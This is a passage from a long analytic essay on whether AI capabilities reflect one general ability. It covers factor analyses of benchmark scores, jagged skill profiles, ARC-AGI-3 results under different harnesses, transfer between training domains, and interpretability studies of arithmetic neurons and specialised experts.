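The record is good evidence that a general architecture can improve gradually, as in Cannell's combination of a general learner and steady progress. Anyone who expects a jump therefore needs a reason other than generality.

But nearly all of this record comes from one architecture. The LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained also followed a smooth scaling law. A forecaster who measured that law perfectly in 2016 would still have had no way to know that a design with a steeper one was a year away. The transformer's scaling law likewise gives no information about any architecture that might replace it.

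The next design might also arrive gradually. If its advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's did, researchers might see little benefit in small experiments and overlook it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only with enough computing power to use them. A new design would then have to wait for hardware, but the wait could be short, because companies now have far larger data centres than anyone had in 2017 and could try a promising design at full size within months.

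Byrnes expects a different kind of insight, one that needs little computing power and no human text. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that the history of language models supports this view. By his estimate, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have made it only about ten times more efficient, so people seem to get close to the best version of an approach soon after they find it. If the same were true of a brain-like algorithm, it could become powerful very quickly, though he calls the analogy weak evidence. The first transformers came close to the best efficiency anyone has since managed, but they still needed years of growing budgets and better data before they could do much of what people now use them for.

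## Whether AI benchmark scores reflect one ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, as people do on mental tests. Several researchers have applied factor analysis to AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. If the scores reflect a single ability, a developer who found a way to raise that ability would make a model better at everything. If they don't, the index is closer to an average of many separate achievements.

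### What the factor analyses found

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac used scores from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The leaderboard covered 3,862 models in March 2024, but many were slightly altered copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, including models with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. The scores came from 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

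Scores on any two tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The researchers had expected a separate factor for each of the four kinds of test, but found only one, which combined reading and specialised knowledge. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or just how much a model has learned. In one of their reasoning tests, models have to give the most plausible continuation of a passage. This is close to what language models are trained to do, so the test may not measure how well a model handles new problems.

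*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

They also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was a version of Raven's matrices. Another required finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already ruled out. The third required sorting cards by a rule that changed without warning. Across the ten models, the average score on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture version of the matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with that benchmark average.

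That is surprising for a test that measures g so well in people. But with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Some models also described visual features that weren't in the pictures, so they may have failed because they couldn't see the shapes properly, even if they could have worked out the rule.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a more varied set of benchmarks, including tests of vision and of using a computer. Here the first component accounted for only about half the variance. A second component was just on the edge of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out long tasks with tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. (Many scores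 were missing, and the analysis filled the gaps using the five most similar models, which could make the data look tidier than they are.)

Epoch AI also compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which each benchmark places the models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark would.

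The general factor's share of the variance depends on which tests researchers choose, as it does in people. It also depends heavily on which models they include.

### Removing the effect of release dates

Krakauer found the largest general factor. Across nineteen models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. The benchmarks were a broad knowledge exam, school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science questions.

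Part of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from mixing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2023 on almost any benchmark, so scores on two benchmarks will correlate even if they measure unrelated abilities. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age.

To remove this effect, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark had risen, from nine percentage points a year on the knowledge exam to 34 on competition mathematics. He then subtracted the trend to get how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. These adjusted scores still correlated at 0.71 on average. If five tests all correlate at r, the first component accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance, which is 77% here. So most of the general factor remains, and a model that is unusually good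 for its date at one of these tasks tends to be unusually good at the others.

Krakauer also analysed the models in separate periods. The table shows the first component's share of the variance in each. The four-benchmark set leaves out the science questions.

| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
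| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

Reasoning models such as o1 arrived in the last period, and Krakauer suggests that a second dimension emerged, separating models that search at length for an answer from models that rely on what they remember. But the 64% is based on four models, and he acknowledges that nobody can confirm it statistically. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average, so the figure is almost no evidence of how strong the general factor was. In every group large enough to test, he compared the results with randomly shuffled scores and found a significant first component but no significant second one.

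The earlier fall, from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, is based on more data, but still only seven models in each period. Krakauer thinks it shows that companies had begun to specialise. He also thinks release dates can't explain it, because models barely improve within six months. However, the period with the 92% figure lasted about a year, long enough, by his own estimate, for competition mathematics scores to rise by about 34 points. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, more of the difference between them comes from luck and faulty questions, which lowers the correlations even if the models haven't specialised.

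He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he removed it from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly arithmetic, because subtracting a model's average from each of its five scores leaves remainders that add up to zero, so a high remainder on one test must be offset by low ones on others. For five equally weighted tests, the correlations between the remainders will average about −0.25 whether or not there is any trade-off.

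The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with the science questions, and school arithmetic still correlated with programming. This pattern slightly resembles the broad abilities below g in people, but when Krakauer adjusted for release dates without removing the general factor, all ten correlations were positive.

### Why models are poor stand-ins for people

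Besides release dates, another problem with treating models as people is that developers train them on much of the same public text. If one company collects more of it or cleans it better, its model will probably score higher in both chemistry and history, even if learning chemistry doesn't help it learn history. The two scores will then correlate because both depend on the same collection of text. Thomson's sampling model explained the correlations in people in much the same way, without a general ability.

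Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at. When Google released Gemini 3, it published the model's results on 19 of them. A company that wants good results across the board has a reason to work on every benchmark it will report. Companies with more money can do more of this preparation, whereas people taking an IQ test usually haven't trained at length for each part.

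Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives further reasons to doubt that models form a statistical "population". Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes so quickly that a factor found one year may not appear the next. The near-copies on Hugging Face are also a problem, because two models adapted from the same original are more like one person taking the test twice than like two people. A sample of several thousand models therefore contains much less independent information than its size suggests.

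A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical ability in particular, their scores should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on history or geography. If all the scores correlate equally, there is no reason to treat mathematics as a separate ability. By this standard, the small difference between Epoch AI's 0.79 and 0.68 is only modest evidence that the categories measure different things.

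### Whether the general factor is just model size

Kearns's main argument is that the single general factor is an illusion created by differences in model size. He analysed 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 sets of puzzles, including detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and working out dates. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. He then built a statistical model in which abilities depend on the number of parameters and scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. This model produced two large factors instead, which accounted for 41% and 36%.

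His other results don't fit this conclusion well. He fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, so nearly all of the change came from the curve. When he adjusted the scores for size directly, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance along the largest dimension fell by about a fifth. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, too, size explained only about a quarter of the differences in the general factor. The number of parameters matters, but models of the same size still differ in ways that affect many tasks at once.

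Even if size explained the whole factor, it wouldn't follow that the factor was an illusion. Size could cause a real general ability, if larger networks learn everything better. Or it could improve many separate abilities at once, the way a higher clock speed makes unrelated programs on a computer run faster. We can't tell which is true just from knowing that size matters.

Kearns's version predicted results on tasks he had left out slightly better on average than a rival method based on principal components, although the difference was not statistically significant. Scores on both of his large factors rise with model size, so a general factor could still underlie them, as one may underlie people's broad abilities.

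### Two worlds that would produce the same scores

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take completely different work to improve, and developers pay for all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

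AI has sometimes looked like many specialised tools and sometimes like one general architecture. AlphaGo could only play Go. A few years later, language models trained on ordinary web text began to beat specialised programs at one language task after another, without separate training for each.

Benchmark scores can look the same whether models have one general ability or many separate ones. Suppose developers train ten abilities, and nothing learned for one helps with another. A model's score on each ability depends on the company's total budget, which it divides equally, and on luck that differs for each ability. If budgets contribute three times as much variance as luck, any two abilities will correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, and the first principal component will account for 78% of the variance. These figures are close to the ones researchers have found in real models, but in this example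 there is no general ability, and the general factor reflects differences in budget.

In the deep world, one discovery could raise scores on everything together. In the contingent world, a better way to teach mathematics would leave the other nine abilities unchanged, and a sudden jump across all ten would need something that made every kind of training cheaper. Epoch AI expects that AI in that world would keep improving at most things, but only while companies could afford to work on each of them.

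Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on long programming tasks, but the resulting models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics, as one might have expected them to be if skill at one carried over fully to the other. Developers also spend large sums on training material for particular industries. This seems to be stronger evidence, since in a purely deep world they could spend the money on the general ability instead. But a company might buy specialised material because it also improves the model at many other things. The real world is probably somewhere between the two, with some skills carrying over widely and others hardly at all.

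*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that a system can perform well across many tasks without having a single trait called intelligence. The paper imagines three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for good average performance across the three sports and succeeds. The second trains for only two of them, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that broad ability and a single underlying trait are different ideas, but it can't establish that language models lack such a trait, because the paper assumes that the sports conflict.

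### A test that could separate them

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions that models could not have seen in training, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. They should correlate in the deep world, because the benchmark would draw on the same ability, but much less in the contingent world, because no developer would have paid to train models in that particular skill.

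Companies don't publish everything they train on, though, so it is hard to know which tests are unusual for a model. A puzzle that looks new to a person might resemble thousands of exercises in the training data. The choice of benchmarks may also be biased, since tests that the best models fail attract more attention than tests they pass. Researchers who looked only at well-known "unusual" tests would probably underestimate how far general ability extends. A fairer comparison would fix a list of unusual tasks in advance, give them all to models released at about the same time, and report every result.

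The tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come close to this idea, but their results are mixed. The overall correlation of 0.86 fits the deep world. The correlation of 0.09 for picture matrices fits either the contingent world or one in which poor vision hides a general ability. Scores on the picture matrices did correlate at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's grid puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. This correlation suggests a visual reasoning skill that the standard benchmarks miss.

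An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could take two copies of one model, train one further on a single skill, and then test both on unrelated tasks. Differences in release date, size and company budget could not explain a difference in the two copies' scores.

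## Uneven skills in AI systems and transfer between tasks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but a single model can still be excellent at one task and very bad at another. The word "jagged" for this comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks, such as coming up with ideas for a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. On another task, which the researchers designed for GPT-4 to get wrong, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. It was hard to tell in advance which tasks GPT-4 could handle.

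In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe models that could solve difficult mathematical problems but might also wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.9. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, Mollick now calls the best systems "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

### How uneven skills can go with correlated scores

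Suppose three models and a typical adult take the same three tests.

| | Essays | Algebra | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Model B | 75% | 70% | 10% |
| Model C | 90% | 90% | 15% |
| Typical adult | 60% | 50% | 80% |

Across the three models, scores on any two tests correlate perfectly, and one general factor accounts for all the variance. Even so, Model C is far better than the adult at essays and algebra but fails at puzzles the adult finds easy.

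This is possible because a correlation compares each score with the average for that test, so it ignores how hard the test is for models in general. Adding 60 points to every model's picture score would make the profiles look much less jagged but leave the correlations unchanged. A strong general factor can therefore coexist with large weak spots. It suggests that the next model will be somewhat better at pictures, but at five points per model the adult would stay ahead for another 12 models.

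### Scoring models on ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured the unevenness one ability at a time. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence that builds on Carroll's hierarchy, and adapted the tests psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

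| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing. GPT-4 got zero for both because the version tested took only text, so part of the improvement came from adding new kinds of input.

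Both models got zero for storing long-term memories, because their parameters stop changing when training ends. GPT-5 can use what someone tells it for the rest of a conversation, but it doesn't learn from experience the way a new employee does. Developers compensate for this by fitting more text into the context window or letting the model search through files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make a system look more general than it is. They expect the context-window workaround to fail on tasks that take days or weeks.

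Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so these totals don't describe the best current models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of AGI, concludes that the systems tested in 2025 don't qualify as AGI under the Hendrycks definition, because it requires parity on every ability.

The total also depends on how we combine the ten scores, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the plain average. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its memory score is zero. If that score rose to 1, the plain average would go from 57% to 58%, but the geometric mean would go from 0 to 49%.

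In a plain average, strengths make up for weaknesses, while the geometric mean is closer to a task in which every part has to work. Hendrycks and colleagues use the plain average but compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst parts. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be badly impaired. That seems right for some jobs, but millions of people found GPT-5 useful, so a geometric mean of zero would be misleading too.

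*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines what it would take to gain the missing points. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering would be enough for nearly all of them. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, while people average 88.9%. Only long-term memory seemed to need a breakthrough, probably one about as big as the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a total above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He has since said that newer models make him more confident in this forecast.

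If this is right, most of the abilities in the profile will improve gradually, and a sudden change is most likely to come from memory. How sudden it is would depend on how much a system can do with the other nine abilities alone.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, puts the player in a simple two-dimensional game without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so a model can win a game and still lose points for taking too many actions.

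All leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released it in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the same standard setup.

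Models seem to have improved mainly at working out what kind of game they were playing. ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the models could be right about the effect of a single action but wrong about how the whole game worked. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* quotes the team's view that Sol did better because it first "correctly orients itself in a new environment". Astra wrote itself compact notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where things were and which moves to make in order.

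Once the best models understood a game's rules, they tended to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Success on a level is therefore close to all or nothing, which may partly explain why the overall score rose so fast.

### The same model in two setups

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model receives at each step. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter used features that OpenAI had designed for its models to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it grew too long.

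With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize told it to do. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at full reasoning. So preserving hidden reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation, and the way the adapter handles a long history may also matter.

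OpenAI had already noticed something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale.

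One narrow problem, losing track of earlier thinking, was therefore holding Astra back in many different games. When the harness removed it, the score rose by 37 points without any change to the model's parameters. This is a small, real case of a weak part limiting everything else. (Remembering the last hundred moves is still not long-term memory in the sense of the ten-ability test, because the model's parameters don't change as it plays.)

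But the harness doesn't explain most of the progress since spring. In the standard setup alone, the best score went from under 1% to 62.7%. The difference between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%, which many news reports compared, reflects both a better model and a better harness.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers can't use the adapter. This is a good reason to rank companies by the standard score. It matters less for judging what Astra can do, because the people who took the test were also allowed to remember their earlier reasoning.

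ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games are small and follow fixed rules. Real work is less constrained, and on a test of professional spreadsheet work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Astra scored 22.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3%. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers and wrote the test, so it has a reason to publish tests that models fail. Without accountants' scores on the same questions, it's also hard to tell whether Astra is weak at this work or the test is just very difficult.

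### Whether training on one skill improves others

If training on one skill improves others, developers can close gaps in a model's skills without working on them directly. Several teams looked for this kind of transfer in 2025 by training small, publicly available models on one subject and testing them on others.

In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), Yang Chen and colleagues at Nvidia trained two models with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, gained 17.2 percentage points on a mathematics competition and 5.8 points on a programming benchmark it had not trained for. The smaller model gained 14.6 and 6.8 points. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to programming, although a point on one test isn't necessarily worth the same as a point on the other.

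*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Among more than 20 models trained to reason, most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The team then trained copies of one model on mathematics in two ways. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while the copy trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them. Training on the same mathematics problems could therefore improve or weaken a model's other skills, depending on the method.

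Transfer also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six fields. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other fields, but they needed training in the field itself to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables. The team attributes this to the models' earlier training, which included a great deal of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three.

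This raises the possibility that training on one subject brings out skills a model already has in another, and teaches it little that is new. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on mathematics but gave out rewards at random, whether its answers were right or wrong. The model's score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Random rewards did not work on several other families of models.

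Skills do transfer, but transfer seems strongest where a model already partly has the second skill. It would therefore help to even out a model's skills in subjects that people have written a lot about, but would do much less for a task that hardly appears in the training text. The models studied were all small, and transfer might be wider in the much larger ones that companies sell.

### Buying practice for one industry at a time

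Developers increasingly pay for training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. An environment might imitate a web browser and an online shop, set the task of buying a pair of socks, and check whether the model bought the right ones. Others imitate the software that people use in accounting, sales or medicine. *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (TechCrunch, 2025) cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

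Epoch AI treats this spending as a possible sign that skills don't carry over fully between kinds of work. It quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things" into training.

Even a very good general learner has to find out how an insurance claim works, just as a clever graduate who joins an insurance company needs training. A more informative measure is whether each new industry needs fewer training environments than the last. Suppose the first industry takes 1,000 environments. If nothing transfers, ten industries take 10,000. If each one needs 30% fewer than the one before, all ten take about 3,200, and the tenth takes about 40. Total spending isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because a company might respond to falling costs by training for more industries.

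### Why the profile is uneven, and how gaps would close

One explanation is that a model is a bundle of separate skills, and developers have worked harder on some than on others. If so, the gaps would close one at a time, roughly in the order that companies paid to close them, and the last would cost as much to close as the first. Models need separate training on logic puzzles and tables, which fits this explanation. Astra's success with unfamiliar games fits it less well, though OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, since 25 of them are public.

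Another explanation is that a model is a general learner that has had much more of some kinds of experience than others. GPT-5 scored 9 or 10 in knowledge, writing and mathematics, the subjects with the most text to learn from. On this view, a gap should close quickly once the model gets the right data or can take in the problem properly, and later gaps should be easier to close.

Results with pictures partly support this. According to Khoja and Hiscott, top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they get the puzzle as text. Haznitrama and colleagues found that GPT-5's score out of 1 on a hidden-token game rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when they added text to the picture, although the text gave no new information about the state of the game. Poor vision could be lowering scores on many tests meant to measure something else. If so, a single improvement in vision would raise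 all those scores at once, which might look like a jump in general intelligence.

But uneven data can't explain the zero for long-term memory. If a model's parameters are frozen at release, more training data won't enable it to keep learning afterwards, so closing that gap requires changing the system's design.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that the profile looks uneven partly because we use people as the yardstick. Their argument goes roughly like this:

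1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals, and there are a huge number of possible goals and environments.
2. Every mind, including ours, does well in some of them and badly in others.
3. There is no neutral way to decide how much each one should count.
4. So a profile that differs from ours isn't a defective version of ours.

People find language easy but are slow at arithmetic and can hold very little in mind. Optical illusions fool us, but nobody takes this as proof that we lack general intelligence. Similarly, changes to a photograph too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it, but a 2019 study found that the classifier was responding consistently to real patterns in the data that people can't see.

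For example, people average 81% on the picture version of the matrices that Haznitrama and colleagues used. The nine people who tried their text version scored only about 44%, while GPT-5 scored between 54% and 61%. If psychologists had always used text, the surprising gap would be in people's abilities.

People's skills are uneven too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and describes a hypothetical system that beats the median person on all of them. If people's scores on the ten faculties followed bell curves and correlated with one another at 0.5, only one person in 11 would beat the median on all ten.

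Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's pattern of strengths to differ from ours for as long as its design does. AI might become superhuman at most things without ever passing through a humanlike stage. We can infer little from this about how fast any particular gap will close. Developers can train a model on a known weakness, so today's gaps may close while people find others.

Measuring AI against human abilities is less arbitrary when the aim is to predict its effects, because employers designed most jobs around what people can do. An AI that fails at one step of a job still needs a person to work with it, so fixing that one failure can suddenly make it far more useful.

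## What is found inside trained networks

Some researchers look inside models to find out whether they have one general ability or many separate ones, because benchmark scores alone can't show which. A transformer repeats the same kind of layer throughout, and its designers don't reserve any part for grammar or arithmetic. Within this uniform design, training could produce a few general mechanisms or many specialised ones.

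To find out which parts of a network cause an answer, researchers switch off one part or replace its activity with activity recorded while the network processed a different question. If the answer changes, that part helped to produce it.

### Arithmetic from narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this method to study how four language models solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. A model might have learned a general procedure, like the column subtraction taught at school, or memorised the answers. While a model worked on 226 − 68, the team replaced the activity of one component with its activity during 21 + 17 and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

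In the model the team studied most closely, the important components alone could reproduce 96% of its performance. In the later layers, where the model formed the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range slightly more likely. The team matched 91% of the most important neurons to recognisable rules like this.

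A few such rules can together pick out an answer that none of them determines alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers from 140 to 160. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three.

When the team switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. The models still solved some of these problems because other rules also contributed to the right answer. Saved copies of one model from different stages of training showed that the rules had built up gradually and were already the main mechanism in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic.

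Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for rules that people would recognise. The models they studied also treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, and a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method. The models had to answer immediately, so the study tested only mental arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues thought that better mathematics might require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Models have since become much better at mathematics through new training methods, with much the same architecture.

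### How separate skills produce a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically how thousands of narrow skills can add up to a smooth scaling law. The derivation assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that a few skills are useful very often and most only rarely.

Suppose each prediction requires exactly one skill, and the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the most common, the third a ninth as often, and the kth 1/k² as often. The most common skill then accounts for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. A model with only the ten most common skills gets 5.8% of predictions wrong. With the 100 most common it gets 0.6% wrong, and with the 1,000 most common, 0.06%.

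Each tenfold increase in skills cuts errors about tenfold, which is a regular scaling law. Each skill still appears all at once, but the hundredth skill improves only 0.006% of predictions, so its appearance wouldn't show on a graph of total error.

If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + α), the avoidable error after a model learns the first n skills is proportional to n^(−α). Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from real language models. At that value, learning ten times as many skills would cut the avoidable error by only 17%.

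They tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of 500 small tasks. Each task was to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd or even number. The networks learned individual tasks suddenly, but their overall error fell smoothly.

The evidence from language was less clear. For some words, the error dropped at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. Those words might depend on several skills, or learning might be gradual, with no separate skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the group's theory usually underestimates how fast error falls as training continues.

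Researchers still use the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to models trained on the same text several times. Repeating the text gives the models no examples of new rare skills. Whether or not the theory is right about language, it shows that a smooth scaling law is not evidence that a model has a single ability.

### Specialised units and experts

Researchers can imitate the selective losses of brain-damaged patients by disabling the units in a network that seem most important for one ability.

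*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports on 17 models in which researchers disabled the neurons that seemed most important for Chinese or for English. Disabling the Chinese neurons damaged Chinese more than English in every model. But each set clearly mattered more for its own language in only five models, and the results changed when the researchers measured importance differently.

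The results for reasoning are weaker still. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, searched 16 models for units specialised for mathematics and for understanding what other people believe. Disabling the "mathematics" units often harmed the understanding of beliefs more than disabling the "belief" units did. Sometimes the least active units mattered more than the most active ones.

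Disabling units is also a crude method. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that setting a neuron's output to zero can give later layers values unlike any they received in training, which may cause damage unrelated to the neuron's normal function. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds that several kinds of grammatical agreement depend on many of the same units. Disabling the 0.5% of units most involved in agreement had an average effect of 5.3% on a grammar test, compared with 1.0% for random units. Disabling 5% of units raised these figures to 15.2% and 12.7%, so the choice of units hardly mattered at that scale.

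Mixture-of-experts models have separate parts by design, but training determines what each "expert" does. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that experts tended to handle particular words or word fragments, whatever the context, rather than subjects such as biology or law. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) found that a few experts handled 85% of the punctuation in one layer of a model it examined.

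Some experts specialise in a subject. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in early layers process parts of words, those in middle layers process syntax, deeper ones retrieve knowledge about particular subjects, and the last ones handle formatting. The degree of specialisation varies a lot between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56% of the experts in one model were used preferentially for either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in another. *MoE Lens* (2026) reports that a small set of experts accounts for most of a model's predictions.

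So training does produce specialised parts, but few match the subjects that people would have chosen. For example, a team building a language model module by module would probably not have planned one for punctuation.

### Concepts that several languages share

Anthropic investigated whether its Claude models had learned each language separately and found that English, French and Chinese share many features. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable, such as smallness or the state of Texas.

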